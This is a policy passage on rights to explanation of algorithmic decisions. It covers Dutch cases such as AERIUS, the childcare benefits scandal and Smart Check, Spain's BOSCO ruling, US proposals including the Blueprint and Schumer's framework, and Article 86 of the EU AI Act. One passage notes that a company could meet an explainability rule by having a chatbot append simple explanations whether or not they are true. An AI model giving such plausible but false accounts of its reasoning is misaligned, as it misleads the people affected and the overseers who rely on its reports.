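AERIUS was far more open than SyRI. Anyone could use it online, and the government had published 190 factsheets about its methods and data. The Council of State still found this insufficient. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, quotes its rule of 17 May 2017 that the responsible ministers had to disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind the program fully, in good time and on their own initiative. Others had to be able to assess this material, or have an expert assess it, and dispute it with arguments. Without this disclosure, opponents of a permit would face a "black box" and be at a disadvantage in court, and the judges could not review the permit properly.

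Benhadi traces the rule to earlier cases about noise. In one, a minister had withheld the coordinates used in a noise model for a ring road in Groningen. The minister argued that objectors could have requested the data or made an appointment to look at it. The Council of State replied that she should have supplied the data without being asked or, if that was impossible, said in the noise report where people could inspect it.

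Benhadi lists ten gaps that the court found in the nitrogen program. The government had not explained how its forecast of falling nitrogen accounted for ammonia levels in the air, which had stopped falling. It had not given the basis for its assumptions about how many farms would close. It had left out the calculations behind a threshold of 0.05 moles of nitrogen per hectare per year, below which a project needed no permit. An expert with AERIUS's complete source code might still not have known where these figures came from, because the people who chose them had not recorded their reasons. An interviewee in Tilburg University's *Algorithmic government* called the case a red flag because "the Minister herself could not explain the system".

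A second ruling in July 2018, Raad van State (2018), arose from a challenge to the route of the Blankenburgverbinding, a road link. According to Verboeket and van den Brink, the ruling limited the duty by distinguishing two types of data. An authority must disclose on its own initiative the data entered for the particular case, although it may leave some out if its decision makes clear what choices it made about those data. It does not have to disclose on its own initiative the standard data that the software uses in every case. People can get the standard data if they need them for an appeal, but should specify which data they want where possible.

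This makes the duty more manageable for authorities, but people may not know what to ask for. If the woman who was refused housing benefit lived in the Netherlands, the city would have to tell her what it had entered about her household. But she would probably have to ask for the statistics it had used to decide that a recent move counts as a risk, and she might not know they exist.

Better disclosure also would not have made the nitrogen program lawful. Environmental campaigners had argued in the 2017 case that the government was counting on improvements that had not happened yet. In May 2019, after a ruling by the CJEU, the Council of State agreed and held that authorities could no longer base permits on the program.

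### The childcare benefits scandal

While the SyRI case was under way, a much larger failure was coming to light at the Dutch tax administration. The administration had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over more than a decade, often because of small errors in their claims for childcare benefits. It demanded that they repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Many parents fell into severe debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

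From 2013 the tax administration used a risk model that learned from past cases to choose which claims officials should check. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data-protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked high-scoring claims were not told why a claim had scored highly. They therefore could not have told a parent why the model had selected their claim.

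The model was only one cause of the scandal. Officials applied the repayment rules extremely harshly, and until October 2019 the Council of State accepted that a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole benefit. The law required officials to give reasons for their decisions throughout this period, but many parents could not find out what they had done wrong, mainly because nobody enforced that duty in time. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had largely blacked out.

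### A successor law and a voluntary register

Soon after the SyRI judgment, the government sent parliament a new bill on sharing and analyzing data, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI". The bill became the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which covers joint work by public bodies, sometimes with private companies, on matters such as organized crime and money laundering. Appelman and colleagues warned that the 2021 version let the government add other areas, including social welfare, by decree.

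The act nevertheless contains safeguards that the SyRI law lacked. As Verboeket and van den Brink explain, a person must check that a result was carefully produced before the partnership passes it on. The partnership must also give the public an accessible explanation of the patterns, indicators or other logic it uses, and it may not use algorithms whose outcomes nobody can trace and verify. The French Constitutional Council set a similar limit on algorithms. People in SyRI's target neighborhoods would have learned from such a public explanation what kinds of facts aroused suspicion, but not whether SyRI had flagged them.

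The government also set up the Algorithm Register, a public website where authorities describe the algorithms they use. The register grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 on 5 June 2026, according to its *Dashboard* (2026). By then 513 organizations had joined, but dozens of the municipalities among them, including Dordrecht and Maastricht, had not published anything. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43.

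These numbers do not show how complete the register is, because registration is voluntary and nobody has a full list of the algorithms in use. The Netherlands Court of Audit came closest to measuring this in 2024, when it asked central government organizations about their AI systems. They reported 433, of which 5%, or about 22, were in the register. Many of the 433 were still experiments, and only 120 were in regular use. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, more than four-fifths of the systems in regular use were missing from the register.

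Most of the 433 systems did not affect citizens or businesses directly, so their absence from the register may matter little. More seriously, the organizations had not carried out an impact assessment for a third of the systems they reported as high-risk. The register has since grown, but its growth can't be compared directly with the Court of Audit's figures because the register also covers local government and simple rule-based software. The data-protection authority has called for mandatory registration, and the government plans to introduce it later.

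### What a register entry tells the person affected

Three entries that Amsterdam published when it launched its own register in 2020 give an idea of how much people can learn.

One register entry describes cars that photograph license plates. Software reads each plate and checks it against a national register of parking rights. If it finds no valid payment or permit, an inspector looks at the images to see whether, for example, the driver was unloading. A driver with a parking fine could use this description almost as a list of possible objections. The software may have misread her plate, the parking register may have been out of date, or the inspector may have overlooked that she was unloading.

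Another register entry describes software that reads residents' complaints about public spaces and uses the words in them to send each complaint to the right department. A resident whose complaint about a broken streetlight went unanswered could learn from the entry that the software may have sent it to the wrong department. She would not need a more detailed explanation, because she could report the light again.

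The third entry covered a model that estimated how likely it was that a reported home was being illegally rented to holidaymakers, so that inspectors could decide which reports to investigate first. The entry described the data and the type of model, and explained that inspectors used SHAP to see which factors had raised or lowered the estimate for each home. A resident who received a visit could read there about the method, but not about what had raised the estimate for her own home. The inspector had that explanation, though it was subject to the weaknesses that researchers have found in SHAP.

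A register is therefore most informative when the software follows a rule that people can apply to their own case, and much less so when a model weighs many factors differently for each person. Either way, people can look up an entry only if they know which system the authority used.

### Amsterdam's open welfare model

Amsterdam also tried to build a risk model that would avoid the faults of SyRI and the childcare benefits model. The model, Smart Check, was meant to identify applications for social assistance that deserved a closer look before the city approved them. The city consulted outside experts and welfare recipients and tested the model for bias. It also gave extensive access to reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, who published their account of the project in 2025.

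The model used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and whether she had received benefits before. It excluded nationality, gender and age. The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. In its basic form, the calculation is

$$\text{score}=b+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_{15}(x_{15})$$

where $b$ is a constant, $x_k$ is the applicant's value for characteristic $k$, and $f_k$ is the learned curve that converts this value into a contribution to her score. The structure resembles SCHUFA's points system. A caseworker can see exactly how much each characteristic added, without a post-hoc method such as SHAP.

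The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. In early tests, it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, although it did not use nationality as an input. Other characteristics can correlate with nationality, and the past investigations may have been biased. The developers gave some training cases more weight and others less, which largely removed the difference.

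In 2023 the city tried the revised model on roughly 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. With so few cases, chance may explain part of the change, but the city could no longer say it had solved the problem. Smart Check also performed no better than the caseworkers, and the city abandoned it in late 2023.

The model was simple enough for caseworkers to follow its calculation for every applicant, but no individual calculation would have shown that it made more mistakes about women. The city discovered this by comparing error rates between groups. SyRI's secrecy had prevented outsiders from making such a comparison.

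Some representatives of welfare recipients objected to Smart Check from the beginning, whatever the tests might show, because they thought the city was treating people who needed help as potential suspects. Amsterdam's openness allowed them to object before the pilot. The city went ahead anyway and stopped only after the model performed badly.

### Spain's order to disclose source code

In Spain, a court ordered the kind of disclosure that SyRI's opponents had failed to get. BOSCO is government software that checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, found that it had rejected some people who appeared to be legally eligible. Civio asked for the source code, and the government refused. Lower courts accepted the government's arguments about intellectual property and security, but on 11 September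 2025 the Supreme Court overruled them and granted Civio access.

The Supreme Court reasoned that when public authorities use software to determine people's rights, citizens need to be able to check that it applies the law correctly. It weighed copyright and security against the public interest in access, rather than treating either as an automatic ground for refusal. It also noted that outside scrutiny can help find and fix security flaws.

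The outcomes differed partly because the groups asked for different things. Civio relied on a right of access to public information, whereas SyRI's opponents mainly wanted the court to set aside a law. The court told them to seek the models through another procedure. The Dutch State also argued that people could use SyRI's indicators to avoid detection. This argument is much weaker for BOSCO, because the conditions for the discount are already public and a household that changes its behavior to meet them qualifies for it.

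BOSCO's source code is also unusually informative because the program is supposed to apply fixed legal rules about income and family circumstances. A programmer can compare each line with the regulation and find where they differ. Source code would have shown much less about AERIUS, whose most disputed assumptions came from forecasts and policy choices made outside the program.

Most people who apply for the discount can't read code, so they depend on groups such as Civio to find errors for them. If Civio finds a faulty rule, the government can correct it for everyone, including people who never appealed. But a widow who has been refused still needs to know which condition she failed according to the program, and the right to see the code does not require anyone to tell her.

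## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the SAFE Innovation Framework

Politicians in Washington have called for AI to be explainable, but Congress has not passed a general federal law requiring it. In October 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which listed protections that Americans should have from automated systems, including a right to know how and why a system affected them. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, proposed in his SAFE Innovation Framework that companies should have to explain their AI's answers to users. Neither document was binding. By July 2025, under a new president, the White House was treating explainability mainly as a subject for research.

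### What the Blueprint asked for

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) was a white paper with five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. According to its disclaimer, it was non-binding, did not constitute government policy and created no legally enforceable rights. It applied to any automated system, however simple, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, so it would have covered the risk score in the housing benefit example.

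The "Notice and Explanation" principle set out what organizations should tell people:

- The public should be able to find a plain-language description of the whole system, including what humans do in it.
- People affected by the system should know that it is in use, who designed it, who operates it, and when it changes in an important way.
- Someone who receives a decision should learn how and why the system contributed to it, either with the decision or soon afterwards.

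The last of these applied even when the system was only one input to the decision, so it went further than the GDPR as the Amsterdam court had read it. Under the Blueprint, the city would have owed the woman an explanation of the score even though a caseworker signed the refusal.

In one of the White House's examples, an older woman with disabilities lost home care funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Her lawyer could not work out why until a witness revealed in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm. A one-sentence notice would have told the lawyer where to look. In another example, people needed to know why a system had refused them benefits. The refusals resulted from data-entry errors and other flaws, which were discovered only after someone demanded an explanation.

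The explanation was supposed to fit its purpose and its reader. Someone preparing an appeal might need different information from someone who was curious, and an expert might need more detail than the person affected. Organizations were expected to do user research to check that people could find, understand and act on an explanation. The White House defined "explanation" broadly, as any mechanism that gives the recipient the understanding needed for the stated purpose, so a web page where the woman could change her entries and see how the score changed might have counted.

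An explanation also had to be "valid", meaning that it accurately reflected the factors that led to the decision. Organizations could simplify explanations if they had scientific support for doing so, and they were to calculate error ranges where appropriate. Few of the explanations in the earlier cases included an estimate of their error.

The Blueprint was strictest about high-stakes systems. If the consequences were serious, or if the setting called for extensive oversight, as in criminal justice, "only fully transparent models should be used". The organization had to be able to explain the system's full behavior in advance, so a post-hoc explanation was not enough. Important decisions had to be explained even if the system was complex. The French Constitutional Council had set a similar limit for fully automated public decisions. But the Blueprint left the level of risk to an assessment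 without specifying who would carry it out, so a lender that rated its own system as moderately risky could have kept using a neural network with SHAP explanations.

*Who Followed the Blueprint?* (Lage, Pruitt and Arnold, 2024) examined public records from 15 federal departments and found limited evidence that the Blueprint had directly influenced them. Only five mentioned it explicitly. The launch announcement, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022), is now in an online archive of the Biden White House, labelled as historical material "frozen in time". The Blueprint had never imposed any duties, so President Trump's administration did not need to repeal it.

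### Schumer's question to the chatbot

Schumer launched the SAFE Innovation Framework on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (transcript in CSIS 2023). SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (of democracy) and explainability. The framework set priorities for bills that senators had yet to write. It was not itself legislative text, as 6abc's *Schumer unveils new AI framework as Congress wades into regulatory space* noted.

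The Blueprint concentrated on decisions about people, but Schumer mainly described someone who asks an AI system a question and gets an unexpected answer. In the prepared text, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he said Congress needed to require companies to develop a system that would show "in simple and understandable terms" why the AI gave this answer over other possible answers and where the answer came from.

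He also admitted that it might not be possible yet. "Even the experts don't always know why these algorithms produce the answers they do", he said, calling explainability perhaps the greatest challenge in AI. He did not want companies to reveal their algorithms, since he thought this would harm innovation and help foreign adversaries, and he thought the average person didn't need to know how they worked. He asked experts and companies to come up with a solution that Congress could use.

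Schumer's two questions differ in how hard they are to answer. Suppose a caseworker gives a chatbot the woman's file and asks whether to approve her application. The underlying language model might give the word "refuse" a probability of 0.7 and "approve" 0.3. Its developer can read these numbers exactly and see that approval was a serious alternative, but can't tell from them what in the file made refusal more likely. The developer could delete the brother's income and run the model again. If the probability of "refuse" fell to 0.2, the income mattered to the answer. But this tests one fact at a time, and removing two facts together might have an effect that removing either alone does not.

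Chance may also be part of the true answer. Chatbots commonly pick each word at random according to the calculated probabilities, so in this example the same file would lead to approval in about three runs out of ten. The facts in the file could not explain why this particular run ended in a refusal.

A system that searches for documents can link to them, which makes it easier to tell where an answer came from. The user can then check whether a document supports the answer, which may be more useful than knowing how the model arrived at it. However, a link doesn't prove that the answer came from the document, since the model may have relied on something it learned in training. Training spreads the influence of a vast number of texts across the model's parameters, so there may be no single source to name.

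### When an explanation is clear but wrong

Two years before the speech, researchers at NIST had explained how a system could satisfy a demand like Schumer's without telling the user anything true. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed these principles for systems that need to be explainable:

1. **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
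2. **Meaningful:** the intended reader can understand them.
3. **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
4. **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, and Phillips and colleagues state that an explanation can satisfy the first two principles without correctly describing how the system produced its output. A letter that clearly gave household income as the reason for the woman's refusal would satisfy both, even if the model had refused her because of her postcode.

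The accuracy of an explanation is also separate from the accuracy of the decision. The city might give an applicant a false reason for correctly refusing her, or truthfully explain how it came to refuse someone who was eligible. Phillips and colleagues noted that researchers had standard measures for the accuracy of decisions but were still developing them for explanations.

Accuracy and clarity can conflict, because a complete account may be too long or technical for its reader. A tornado warning gives almost no reasons, and its brevity helps people act quickly. Phillips and colleagues therefore allowed the amount of detail to vary. The Blueprint similarly set separate requirements for explanations to be clear and valid. In his speech, Schumer repeatedly called for simplicity but proposed no way to check whether an explanation was accurate.

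In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could discuss its output with a user, both answering follow-up questions and asking its own. Chatbots now do this routinely. A chatbot can rephrase its explanation until the user understands it, which helps with the second principle but not the third.

### What the Senate did with the demand

Schumer organized nine closed-door meetings, called AI Insight Forums, at which senators heard from experts. His original list of topics separated copyright from transparency, explainability and alignment (making AI act as people intend), but he combined explainability and copyright in the seventh forum, a three-hour session on 29 November 2023. The headline of Axios' *Next Senate AI forum will focus on IP and copyright* (2023) did not mention explainability.

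Schumer's own wording had also changed by the time of the session. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that users should be able to know where an answer came from, but no longer asked why the system had chosen it over another. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) returned to the question of why, "especially in high-impact areas like finance, health care, and criminal justice". He said companies should "lead the way" in making their systems understandable, but did not repeat that Congress needed to require it.

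The witnesses had good reasons to concentrate on high-impact decisions. In a statement that Brookings published as *Making AI more explainable to protect the public*, Nicol Turner Lee stressed that ordinary people need to understand how AI affects their eligibility for things like mortgages, college places and jobs. In many such cases, designers can choose a model that people can follow.

In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin proposed a rule for high-stakes decisions based on tables of data with uncertain outcomes. The rule would allow a black box only if no equally accurate interpretable model can be built, and it would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many medical decisions. Rudin's example was 2HELPS2B, a points table for estimating a critically ill patient's risk of seizures. Neurologists add up the points from the patient's brain measurements,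 and according to Rudin the result is as accurate as any black box built from the same data. She did not extend the rule to language generation.

Michael Capps, whose company Howso develops explainable AI software, recommended another approach, in which the software keeps the training records and bases each answer on the most similar ones. If a bank approved the ten applicants most like Jane Doe, the software recommends approving her and can show her those ten cases. If the bank approved six and refused four, the software can report that the answer is uncertain. Capps called this proof that transparent AI is available today, but accepted that a black box like ChatGPT is probably good enough for a customer service chatbot.

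Seeing similar cases can help people notice inconsistency, which a lender's list of factors does not. But the cases don't show that the earlier decisions were fair, and the result depends on how the software measures similarity. If the lender had refused ten similar applicants because of prejudice, the software could accurately list those refusals as the basis for an eleventh.

In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap for legislation. The group proposed raising non-defense AI spending to at least $32 billion a year, with explainability among the research topics to be funded. It also acknowledged that an opaque system may be unacceptable where existing law requires a clear understanding of how the system works. But it only encouraged committees to consider case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses and to explore "if and when an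 explainability requirement may be necessary".

The roadmap had a section with "Explainability" in its title. The section's recommendations covered topics such as telling people when products use AI, disclosing training data and labeling the origin of digital content, but none concerned explaining an AI system's output. Schumer had asked where an answer came from, while the recommendations on digital content addressed a narrower question, such as whether a camera or an AI had produced a picture.

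The table sorts the main demands by what people were supposed to receive: notice, a general account, the grounds for a decision, or the computation. For each demand, it also compares what developers could provide for a language model at the time with what they can provide in December 2026.

| Demand | Meaning of "explain" | When made | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people AI is in use (Blueprint, roadmap) | Notice | Feasible | Feasible |
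| Describe the system (Blueprint) | General account | Feasible for its purpose, data and test results | Feasible for the same matters |
| Explain an individual outcome accurately (Blueprint) | Grounds | Not reliable if the model determined the outcome | Still not reliable |
| Explain the full behavior of a high-risk system in advance (Blueprint) | Computation | Not feasible | Not feasible |
| Show why the model chose this answer (Schumer) | Grounds and computation | Tests of particular facts only | Same tests, plus partial tracing of some answers |
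| Show where an answer came from (Schumer) | Grounds, if it means a source to check; otherwise computation | Feasible for documents the system searched, but not generally for training data | Common for searched documents; still limited for training data |

### Interpretability as research to fund

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The interpretability section, in the copy archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins by acknowledging, much as Schumer had, that people who build language models "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". Schumer had worried about users and the public, while the plan focuses on the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in defense and other settings where lives are at stake.

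America's AI Action Plan recommended starting a research program led by DARPA, giving interpretability priority in the next national plan for AI research, and holding an event where academics would test AI systems for transparency, security flaws and other properties. It did not propose giving explanations to people affected by AI decisions. Elsewhere it called for removing regulations that hinder AI.

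Commentators disagreed about how significant this was. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, welcomed major investment in interpretability as central to the plan. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) listed interpretability among the gaps that might require more federal involvement. Funding so far gives some support to AEI's view.

In January 2026 the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) reviewed what agencies had done. It listed up to $100 million for remotely operated laboratories and $152 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia for open AI models, but no award for interpretability. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence*, part of the agency's budget request for fiscal year 2026, had included the explainability of AI-based decisions in a long list of research the agency would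 support.

The program the plan had recommended became AI Forge, a joint effort by DARPA and NSF to connect universities, AI companies and government. DARPA (2026) based AI Forge's research challenges partly on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies. In a company blog post, *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, Griffin (2026) dates the announcement to 1 June and counts 15 challenges, which also cover keeping AI under control and protecting it from attack. Griffin puts each project at $750,000 to $3 million. If that is right, funding one project at the maximum for every challenge would cost $45 million, less than a third of the amount for the open models.

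NSF planned to launch the forum in summer 2026 under a nonprofit administrator. An undated page on the forum's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

NSF's *AI Forge* describes the goal as AI that is "understandable to its operators". DARPA had chosen similar users for its explainable-AI program a decade earlier. The results could help other people too, since a method that reliably shows an analyst why a model flagged a target might also show a caseworker why a model flagged an applicant. But the applicant would need a law or policy to get that explanation from the caseworker.

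Several federal proposals in the second half of 2026 were about overseeing AI companies. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create reporting requirements for the military's large AI contractors. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers an advocacy group's proposal that companies disclose how AI helps them develop new models. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) describes a House member's attempt to add rules on containing AI systems to a pending bill. Company reports could help the government notice dangerous systems, but they would not explain a model's low score to a rejected applicant.

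The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commenting on a recent executive order, argued that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. The Federation had also urged the government to favor interpretable AI when buying systems for high-stakes uses. An agency could do this without Congress creating a new right, and suppliers would have a commercial reason to offer interpretable models.

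### Research goal or false promise

Lawmakers have a good case for demanding explanations before anyone knows how to provide them. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO and several partners held a contest to predict loan defaults. Rudin told the senators that the organizers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they did not think an interpretable model could be accurate. By 2022, new algorithms had produced models for the same data that were as accurate as deep learning and fit on an index card. If lawmakers had treated the organizers' belief as fact, they would have set their standard too low.

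That success involved a table of credit records, so it doesn't show that researchers will find an equally simple replacement for a language model. Even if they never do, a demand for explanations can be useful. Under the Blueprint's rule for high-risk systems, organizations were supposed to use a model they could explain in the meantime. The rule's main weakness was that it was voluntary.

The objection that politicians were promising something no one could deliver applies more strongly to Schumer's speech. He said every user should be able to learn why an AI gave its answer, although he acknowledged that even experts often didn't know. He was asking for help with an unfinished bill. But a law based on his wording would have been worth little without a test of whether the explanations were accurate, because a company could have complied by having its chatbot write a simple paragraph after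 each answer, whether or not the paragraph was true.

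## The right to explanation in the EU AI Act

The Blueprint called for organizations to explain a decision even if software had been only one input to it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act makes a similar demand legally binding. A person can ask for an explanation when an organization bases a significant decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if an employee made the final decision. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so people probably can't use the right yet.

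### What providers and deployers must do first

A deployer can explain its decisions only if it knows enough about the system, so the duties begin with the provider. Article 13, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what the system can do to help explain its output.

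The word "interpret" could mean two things here. Suppose a tool gives a job applicant's CV a score of 61. In a weak sense, the employer can interpret the score if it knows that the number estimates how well the CV fits the job, and how often such estimates are wrong. In a stronger sense, the employer also has to know what in the CV led to a score of 61 instead of 84.

If the tool runs on a language model, its provider can meet the weak standard with test results. The provider might not be able to sell the tool lawfully under the strong standard, because no one can yet reliably explain why a language model produced a particular output. Article 8 requires providers to take the "generally acknowledged state of the art" into account, which favors the weak standard.

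Article 14 requires human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output with the available tools, disregard or reverse that output, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center for Austria's social affairs ministry, notes that Article 14 requires only general supervision, not a detailed examination of every decision.

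Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. An employer could do this with one sentence in a job advertisement. The Research Institute argues that the notice must also mention the right to an explanation. Article 50 requires notices about chatbots and deepfakes, and Article 53 requires documentation from makers of general-purpose models, but neither entitles anyone to an explanation of a decision.

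### Who can ask for an explanation

Article 86 applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. The annex covers biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement, migration, the courts and elections. It also covers essential services, including public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and emergency calls.

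The woman refused housing benefit would have a good claim, because the annex includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits. It wouldn't matter that a caseworker signed the refusal. She would have to consider the decision harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, but her own view of that is sufficient under the article.

The city might reply that the score played only a small part. Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, while recital 171 speaks of decisions based "mainly" on it. The Research Institute says the output must not play a subordinate role if the article is to apply. To show that the score played a larger part, the woman may need the information she is asking for.

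The right has several other limits. A provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence decisions, unless the system profiles people. EU or national law may also restrict the right, for example to protect trade secrets. The Research Institute adds that lawyers still struggle to distinguish an AI system from a simple algorithm. A short points table, which would be the easiest kind of model to explain, might therefore fall outside Article 86.

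Finally, Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. This makes its relationship to the GDPR important.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | The organization that controls the use of the data | The deployer |
| Which systems | Any automated processing of personal data | AI systems for the listed high-risk uses |
| A human takes the final decision | Not covered if the human's part was meaningful, according to the Amsterdam court; covered if the decision-maker draws strongly on an automated score | Covered if the decision rests on the system's output |
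| What the person can learn | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Deadline | One month, with possible extensions | None |
| Maximum fine for a company | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None specifically for breaching Article 86 |

CK, who was refused a phone contract, already has a right to an explanation under the GDPR. It is unclear whether having this right would prevent her from also using Article 86. The Research Institute advises companies to assume that both rights apply and to address both in one letter.

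### Whether anyone can use the right yet

The EU changed the Act's dates through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation kept 2 August 2026 as the general starting date but postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows. The postponed provisions include Article 6, which classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk, and Articles 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its starting date is still 2 August 2026.

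The Act doesn't specify how the right works in the sixteen months between these dates, which leaves the question open to interpretation. A rejected applicant could argue that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. Legislators named the sections they postponed and did not include Article 86. The employer could reply that the article covers only *high-risk* systems, and that no system has this status until Article 6 applies. Until then, the employer also can't use Article 6 to show that its tool is exempt.

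The employer has a better argument under Article 111(2), which covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the rules in Chapter III began to apply. The Act applies to operators of these systems (a term that includes deployers) only if the design changes significantly from that date onward. For Annex III systems, the date is most naturally read as 2 December 2027. Every system in use today is older than that, so a person rejected in December 2026 probably has no claim under Article 86. The wording is not perfectly clear, because different parts of Chapter III have different starting dates, and a court could still give more weight to Article 86's own date.

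On this reading, a private employer could keep using a tool from before December 2027 without ever owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, as long as the tool's design doesn't change significantly. Replacing its language model might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so the woman refused housing benefit might not be able to use the right until then.

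*The AI Omnibus* (EDRi, 2026), by a group of civil-society organizations, warns that the delay encourages providers to put systems on the market before the new deadline. The GDPR still applies in the meantime, but it helps people less when a human was involved in the decision about them.

### A rejected job application

Suppose that in 2028 an employer buys a new tool for ranking CVs, which the vendor built on another company's language model. The employer receives 300 applications for a job as a delivery planner. The tool scores each CV from 0 to 100, and a recruiter reads only the 20 highest-scoring CVs. One man scores 61, comes 74th and is rejected.

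Annex III includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 count tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, adds that this may be so even if a human makes the final decision. The man asks for an explanation, and the employer replies:

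> We used an AI system to rank applications by how well they matched the job advertisement. A recruiter used the ranking to choose candidates for interview. Other applicants matched our requirements for experience and qualifications more closely.

This answer is close to the minimum that might satisfy Article 86. It gives the system's role and names two elements of the decision. The employer could write it using only the description of the tool's purpose in the vendor's instructions, and could send the same letter to all 280 people whose CVs the recruiter never opened. The man would not learn that he was one of them, or what he could dispute.

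Article 86 doesn't mention scores, weights or input data, so an employer could defend a letter that explains a decision without them. But the article refers to the elements of "the decision taken", which suggests an explanation of the affected person's own case. Recital 171 also says that the explanation should help people exercise their rights.

The Research Institute therefore expects much more, including the person's input data, the weighting of the criteria, and whether a human could correct the result and did so. Its list is advice, and the courts may not adopt it. The Institute also considers it enough to describe the system's contribution as low, medium or high, which an applicant would find hard to check.

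A fuller answer might read:

> Our AI tool scored 300 CVs, and yours came 74th with a score of 61. A recruiter read only the top 20, so nobody read yours. The job requires three years of delivery planning, and your CV lists four years as a "dispatch coordinator". When we changed only that title to "delivery planner", your average score over 20 runs rose from 61 to 84, which would have put you 12th. If the work was the same, you can tell us by 30 June and a recruiter will review your application.

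The man now has something to contest. The letter contains a counterfactual explanation and doesn't describe the model's computation. The explanation is still selective, because the employer chose which change to test. Deleting a two-year childcare gap might have raised his score just as much, and that would be a more serious reason to complain.

The employer would need several things from the vendor to write this letter:

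- a record of the CV as the tool read it, the instructions that went to the language model, and the resulting score
- access to the same version of the model, so that it can run altered CVs
- figures on how much the score varies when the same CV goes through the tool repeatedly
- test results for different groups of applicants, so that it knows which unfair patterns to look for.

The Act only partly guarantees these. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but the Act lists what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems. A CV tool's logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, which might not require a copy of each CV. Article 13 requires test results about particular groups only "when appropriate", and it doesn't expressly give the employer a way to rerun an old application.

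The vendor has a similar problem because another company controls the language model. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. But if the model's maker has withdrawn the old version by the time the man writes, nobody may be able to repeat the test. The employer should settle these points in its contract before using the tool.

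MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation* criticizes Article 86 for neglecting this division of responsibility. The applicant has a right to an explanation only from the employer, which may know little about the model. Articles 13 and 25(4) partly address this criticism, but they give the applicant no right to information from the vendor or the model's maker.

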